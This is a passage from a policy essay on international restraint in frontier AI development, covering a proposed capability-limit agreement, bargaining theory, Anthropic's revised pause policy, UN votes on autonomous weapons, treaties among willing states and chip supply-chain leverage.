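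Finke recommends starting with a limit and working out the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

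States could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that starts to catch up, and he bases the notice period on the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far, about four months. The clause protects the signatories from outsiders, but it also weakens their commitment to each other, because a party could prepare in secret, give notice and resume training four months later.

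What happens by default when the five years end may matter more than the criteria. If the limit lapses unless everyone agrees to extend it, a government that wants to race can wait for it to expire. If the limit continues until everyone agrees to relax it, the most cautious government can keep it in place. Finke's plan seems closer to the first arrangement, which would make it easier to sign but leave supporters of restraint in a weak position in year five.

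Finke also assumes that governments fear AI roughly as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That might be true of governments willing to negotiate such an agreement, but it isn't true of the American government now.

### Why lasting terms are harder to agree

Two governments that both want restraint would still have to agree on the details. The United States might want a cap that preserved its lead, while China might want one that let it catch up first. Each might hold out for its own cap even if it preferred the other's to no deal.

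Political scientists had often argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon agrees that a long future helps states enforce a deal, but he shows that it can also delay one. If the terms will last for decades, slightly better terms benefit a state every year, so it has reason to hold out for them.

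In Fearon's model, two states prefer different versions of a deal, and both suffer until one gives way. In one example, leaders value next year's benefits about 10% less than this year's. They take one year to agree on average, and they agree within a year 63% of the time. If they discounted the future by only 2% a year, the same formula would give an average wait of five years. These figures describe the slowest way the talks could go. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear prediction when states can offer many compromises between the two versions.

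In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. An American official who thinks China will run short of advanced chips might reason the same way today.

Verification affected what the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on. They bargained for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests but got stuck on inspections inside the Soviet Union. In 1963 they agreed instead to a partial ban, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Reconnaissance satellites later made it practical to negotiate limits on missiles. A first AI agreement might likewise cover only very large training sites, even if the negotiators were more worried about research that nobody can see.

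Short terms should help, according to Fearon's model, because states have less reason to hold out when the deal won't last long. A six-month limit on the largest training runs ought to be easier to agree than a permanent one. But there are several reasons to doubt that short terms would be enough for AI:

- Six months might decide who leads for years afterwards, so a short agreement could still have lasting effects.
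- If governments expect to renew the first version, they will bargain over it as though it were permanent. Fearon notes that earlier bargains within an institution influence later ones.
- Developers who know when the limit ends can stockpile chips and prepare their next training runs.
- Every renewal is another chance to fail. The United States and Russia extended the New START treaty in 2021 only two days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty lapsed in 2026.

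Renewable terms work best if the parties can change the limit at each renewal and neither can gain a decisive lead within one term. The second condition is hard to guarantee while AI is improving this fast. The political scientist Tingley also argues that when a party expects its position to weaken, caring more about the future gives it more reason to choose conflict over a deal. Short terms would not reassure a government that expected to be weaker by the first renewal.

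Fearon also finds that a state may settle sooner if it fears that the others will go ahead without it. France and Germany pressured Britain this way during talks on the European single market. The same threat could work on a country with one or two developers, but not on the United States or China, because a limit that left out either one would be worth little to the rest.

### Anthropic's changed pause policy

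In its first safety framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. According to the new policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version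 3.4* (2026) in July.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, writers disagreed about what such promises had meant. One said that his work on "if-then" commitments had generally included escape clauses. Another replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way to say "unless our rivals don't".

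Anthropic's reasoning matches the game, in which holding back alone gives the worst payoff. But it isn't independent evidence for the game, because a company that simply wanted to keep selling models would give the same reason. The episode does show that a developer can withdraw a unilateral promise just when keeping it might start to put the developer at a disadvantage.

Nine months later Anthropic did briefly hold back alone. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed training its next model, which had been due to start in November, by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before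 using newly trained ones to research their successors. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

Mathur reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. A company can apparently give up a few weeks without a promise from its rivals. Investors didn't seem to mind either, since the company's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But the company chose the length of the delay and can end it whenever it likes. For stronger restraint, Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block training at every frontier developer, which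 would be matched restraint within one country.

### The case against restraint

Many critics think restraint would help China. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a limit that China also obeys. The main dispute is therefore whether the United States could tell if China was cheating.

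Critics of a research ban have strong evidence that small projects are almost impossible to find and that better methods gradually make a cap on computing power less effective. Supporters reply that a ban can work without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, although he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, work at 5% of today's rate would take twenty years to achieve what now takes one. That would leave time for a good deal of safety research, but the estimate would not hold if a secret project could use AI systems to do most of its work.

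Others object that a long halt could delay benefits such as new medicines, and that people who died waiting for them would be victims of the policy. Supporters can answer that companies would still sell their existing models, and that a limit with stated exit conditions delays the benefits rather than abolishing them. This answer persuades only people who think the danger is serious, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero has no reason to accept even a short delay.

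A limit might also make the eventual race more dangerous. If developers kept buying chips while the limit was in force, they could train far stronger models as soon as it ended, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study the stages in between. Finke proposes raising the cap in steps, which would solve much of this problem if the parties agreed on each step. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use all those chips at once, so a durable agreement would need to control the stock of chips as well as their use.

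Enforcing a research ban could require governments to search laboratories, read researchers' code and monitor their computers. A government could misuse those powers against critics or commercial rivals. Limiting only very large training runs would avoid most of this, because inspectors can check those runs at a small number of sites. But small-scale research would continue, so the limit would slow AI development without stopping it.

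## What states do when consensus fails

A government that blocks a text stops only that meeting from adopting it. The others can still extend the talks, take the text to a body that decides by vote, write a treaty among themselves, or settle for an agreement in a smaller group.

### Extending the talks

Extending the talks takes the least effort, because the parties only have to agree on a new mandate or a date for the next meeting. Objectors seldom refuse, since talks that need their consent can't do them much harm. In November 2026, the parties to the weapons convention gave their expert group two more years.

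The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, shows how long a consensus rule can block agreement. It needs consensus even for its programme of work, and it has produced no treaty since it worked on the nuclear test ban in 1996. Pakistan has held up talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons since 2009, because it thinks such a ban would lock in India's larger stocks.

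Governments still send the Conference work. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 177 to 2, with Israel and the United States against, for a resolution that reaffirmed the Conference's "primary role" in negotiating on an arms race in space, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The Conference appeals to governments because all nine nuclear-armed states belong to it, so any treaty it produced would have their agreement.

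### Taking the text to a vote

In August 1996, India blocked the nearly finished test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It also objected to a clause under which the treaty could not take effect until 44 named states had ratified it, because India was one of them.

Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, where India had no veto. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

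The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, including India, have ratified it. When the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996 over India's objection, it could not remove that requirement without reopening negotiations. India could therefore still keep the treaty from taking effect, even though it had failed to block the text. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Five other listed states, including the United States and China, have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

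The Arms Trade Treaty was adopted more easily, but not by consensus. It sets rules for exporting conventional weapons and forbids a sale if the exporter knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain war crimes. The General Assembly had called a conference to finish the text by consensus, but Iran, North Korea and Syria objected on 28 March 2013. Mexico suggested adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no agreed definition of consensus. Espinosa had done something similar at Cancun. Russia protested, and the conference ended without a treaty.

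Supporters then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. The same three states voted against it, and 23 abstained, including Russia, China and India. This time the treaty needed only fifty ratifications, from any states, to enter into force, and it did so in December 2014. Drafters who expect a few important states not to ratify should avoid making entry into force depend on them.

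Both votes came after years of negotiation by consensus, so most of the major powers had already shaped the texts and the Assembly had little drafting left to do. There is no such text on AI capability for states to bring to the Assembly.

### Treaties among the willing

States that want stronger rules can also leave the blocked forum and hold their own conference. A sponsor invites governments that already accept the aim, and the participants adopt the treaty by vote if they can't reach consensus. Outsiders can observe or join but can't block the treaty.

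Canada pursued a landmine ban outside the consensus process. In May 1996, states had tightened the rules on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without banning them. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa to sign a ban by the end of 1997. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other states refused, and the United States withdrew the day before the conference adopted the text. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

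Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006, the parties to the weapons convention failed to agree to open talks on a ban. Norway launched its own process in February 2007, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 signed it that December. To keep America's allies in the process, the negotiators let treaty members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons.

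In November 2026, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to spend five years on autonomous weapons, pointing out that states can agree treaties in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cited The Guardian. She may have had these two cases in mind. Both took roughly 15 months, but they were quick partly because the largest military powers were absent or had no veto.

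Supporters of the nuclear ban combined the two methods. The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to call a conference open to all states, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. In July 2017 the conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

| Treaty | Main states outside | What outsiders did afterwards |
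| --- | --- | --- |
| Test ban (1996) | India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; the US and China never ratified | India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea six times from 2006; the US and China openly tested nothing for the next quarter-century |
| Landmines (1997) | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | Open trade in the mines almost stopped; Russia has laid them widely in Ukraine |
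| Cluster munitions (2008) | US, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine | The last American maker stopped production in 2016; the US sent stocks to Ukraine in 2023 |
| Arms trade (2013) | Russia and India; the US signed but renounced its signature in 2019 | China, which had abstained, joined in 2020; Russia and the US kept exporting on their own terms |
| Nuclear ban (2017) | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member | They kept their arsenals |

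Outsiders would have shown some of this restraint without the treaties. The United States stopped exporting landmines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa signing, and held its last nuclear test the same year. The best evidence that the treaties affected outsiders comes from companies. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and campaigners who track production now count about a dozen. When the American manufacturer Textron gave up cluster munitions, it cited the political environment as well as weak orders. The United States had never joined the treaty banning them, but some of Textron's likely customers and investors were in countries that had.

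These effects can fade when governments feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the landmine treaty by February 2026 because they feared Russia, which never joined. The norm still has wide formal support. In December 2025, while those withdrawals were under way, the United Nations recorded 159 votes for the General Assembly's annual resolution promoting the treaty and only one against, from Russia.

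The nuclear ban has had the least visible effect on states outside it. In the same session, 119 states voted for a resolution that welcomed it and 45 voted against, so the number of supporters had barely changed in eight years. The treaty's members held their first review conference at the end of 2026, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. ETV Bharat reported that the 75 members called on those states to keep the weapons under human control and warned about adding AI to command systems.

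### General Assembly votes on AI

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Its First Committee votes first, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Year | What supporters asked for | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
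| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva text, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163–5–9 | – |

Russia and Belarus voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons every year. India, Mali and Niger joined them in the committee vote in 2023, according to the United Nations, and North Korea joined them in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In 2025, 156 states voted for the resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it in the full Assembly that December.

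The figure of 163 states that the Red Cross cited in Geneva comes from the committee vote of October 2026. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the nine that abstained. Support was almost the same as in 2023, although supporters were now asking for negotiations rather than a report.

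They may have felt free to ask for more because the United States already opposed them. Human Rights Watch reported that American opposition had kept a negotiating mandate out of the 2024 text. The United States did not vote against that text or abstain, so the concession seems to have worked. Once the United States began voting against much milder wording in 2025, they had no reason to keep making that concession.

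The United States also changed sides on a broader resolution about military AI, supporting the 2024 version but opposing the next one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly adopted the second version in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also against. The vote led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, where states and non-governmental organisations discussed military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The opponents could not prevent the discussion, though no state had to accept any obligations.

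A resolution on AI in nuclear command systems had a much narrower majority, 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The British, French and American governments had all declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* overstates the meaning of their votes when it treats the opposition of nuclear-armed states and their allies as a sign of grave danger. The three governments may have objected to a majority of non-nuclear states telling them how to run their arsenals.

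The Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both on civilian AI. Six months later it voted 117 to 2 to approve the panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because one of the members was Russian. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and complained about how the UN had selected its members.

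The panel went to work despite American opposition. Two Americans sit on it, and it was due to present a preliminary report at the Dialogue in July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). It can study the risks of frontier models without anyone's permission, but it can't force developers to give it access to their laboratories.

Any government can seek a majority vote, including those that block texts elsewhere. In November 2026 the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) describes a text that opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access and does not cover military uses.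 Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and relies on Russia's own envoy, so his claim that Western governments used "various pretexts" to oppose the draft deserves some caution.

Fewer than half of the states that took part voted yes, but the draft passed because abstentions do not count. If the full Assembly adopts it, Russia will be able to cite a UN resolution on AI, as its opponents cite theirs on autonomous weapons. Voting gets around a veto but risks producing several conflicting texts, each backed by a different majority.

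### Acting in a small group

States can negotiate in a small group whose members are chosen before drafting begins. The G7 announced its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and by the end of October had published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, covering areas including testing before release, incident reporting and security. About twenty organisations had reported on their practices by the spring of 2025, and a "Friends Group" lets other countries support the process without joining the G7.

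The seven governments could move quickly because they already agreed on a good deal and asked companies only for voluntary steps. China had no part in writing the code, so its government is unlikely to treat it as a common standard. The military AI summit in A Coruña had a similar problem. Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, relaying Reuters, reports that France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine endorsed the summit's principles but the United States and China did not.

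The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, went further and wrote a binding treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, under President Biden, signed on the first day, as did Britain and the EU.

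The negotiators secured American participation by giving governments flexibility over how they treat private companies. Governments must apply the convention to their own use of AI and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

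Even a binding treaty among mostly like-minded states put few firm duties on the companies that build frontier models, and it set no limit on capability. American ratification is also unlikely during the Trump administration, because the administration opposes international rules.

### Whether the threat moves objectors

Threatening a vote or a rival treaty might be more useful than holding the vote or signing the treaty. In the veto model, a government that likes the status quo sits at 0 and accepts nothing stronger. Suppose a treaty written without it would leave it two units worse off through lost sales and reputation. It should then accept a consensus text of strength up to 2 if the others would drop their treaty in return. If it expects no loss from the rival treaty, the threat gives it no reason to accept a stronger text.

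Cluster munitions are the clearest case of a threat that worked, at least at first. The United States had opposed negotiations in the weapons convention, but it announced its support for them in June 2007, four months after Norway launched its own process. By November the parties had told their experts to "negotiate a proposal". The timing is hard to explain without Norway's process.

The objectors then offered a modest compromise. The draft that reached the convention's review conference in 2011 would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them members of Norway's treaty, refused it because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions acceptable again. The rival treaty had led the objectors to negotiate, but it also gave its supporters a better alternative to the compromise, and this time they used the consensus rule to block.

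The threat of a General Assembly vote did not stop Iran, North Korea and Syria from objecting to the arms trade treaty in March 2013, though all three could see that the Assembly would probably adopt it within days. A treaty they would never join could not bind them, and Syria depended on imported weapons to fight a civil war. At the 1995 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a majority could extend the treaty for every party, so opponents had good reason to bargain.

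Russia's position on autonomous weapons is closer to Syria's in 2013. By the summer of 2026 it had lost three annual votes, and the Assembly's resolutions had done it very little harm. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that all 128 parties to the convention accepted the expert group's text that September. In October, 163 states voted for negotiations, and in November Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate". The votes may have helped get "an instrument" into the mandate, but nobody can separate their effect from that of three years of drafting.

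A treaty outside the convention would be a more serious threat to Russia, but Russia has little reason to fear a rival conference until a government calls one. Antena 3 reports that more than 100 states called for new law in Geneva, about as many as adopted the cluster munitions treaty in Dublin. But no government has yet invited the others to a signing, as Canada and Norway did. *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that on 30 November all the parties on the Austrian parliament's foreign affairs committee backed a ban on autonomous weapons and wanted Austria to keep seeking it through the UN.

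Votes can also become a ritual. The Assembly has approved a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons for 33 years in a row, and the nuclear-armed states have come to tolerate it. The latest version, which mentions the failure of the 2026 review conference, passed in committee by 150 votes to 7 that October, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

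### Frontier models are harder to reach than mines

A weapons treaty can do a lot of good even if the great powers stay out. The United States and Russia have not joined the landmine treaty, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, making people in many countries safer. They could do this without the great powers because each member had something of its own to give up.

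A treaty limiting AI capability would achieve little by itself without the United States and China, because most countries have no frontier models to give up. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those two might still stigmatize machines that hunt people, and an army might hesitate to be seen using them. Training a more capable model carries no comparable stigma, since customers want such models and they may also help to design medicines.

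Supporters of a treaty among willing states reply that outsiders still depend on its members. The treaty's norms can influence a company through its employees and investors even when its government refuses to sign. Members have more leverage through access to their markets. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, and a larger group of countries could require independent tests before any sale to their citizens. An American developer might then test every model the same way to avoid maintaining two versions.

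Making market access conditional on safety rules would work better for controlling how AI is deployed than for restraining its capabilities. A government can keep an unsafe product off its market, but this doesn't give it power over a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. If the rules became too burdensome, the developer could withdraw from those markets and sell elsewhere, though it would lose a great deal of revenue by leaving all of Europe.

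Governments could also use the chip supply chain to limit training itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory used with them. If all three governments agreed to allow sales only to developers that accepted a limit on training, even an American developer would find it hard to ignore them.

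South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan would be taking an enormous risk if they used their control of the chip supply chain against the United States. South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence and cannot normally join UN treaties, and ASML's machines contain American parts that give Washington a say over their export. The Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, so control of the supply chain can restrict a great power. But it did so under American pressure, and acting against the United States would take far more courage.
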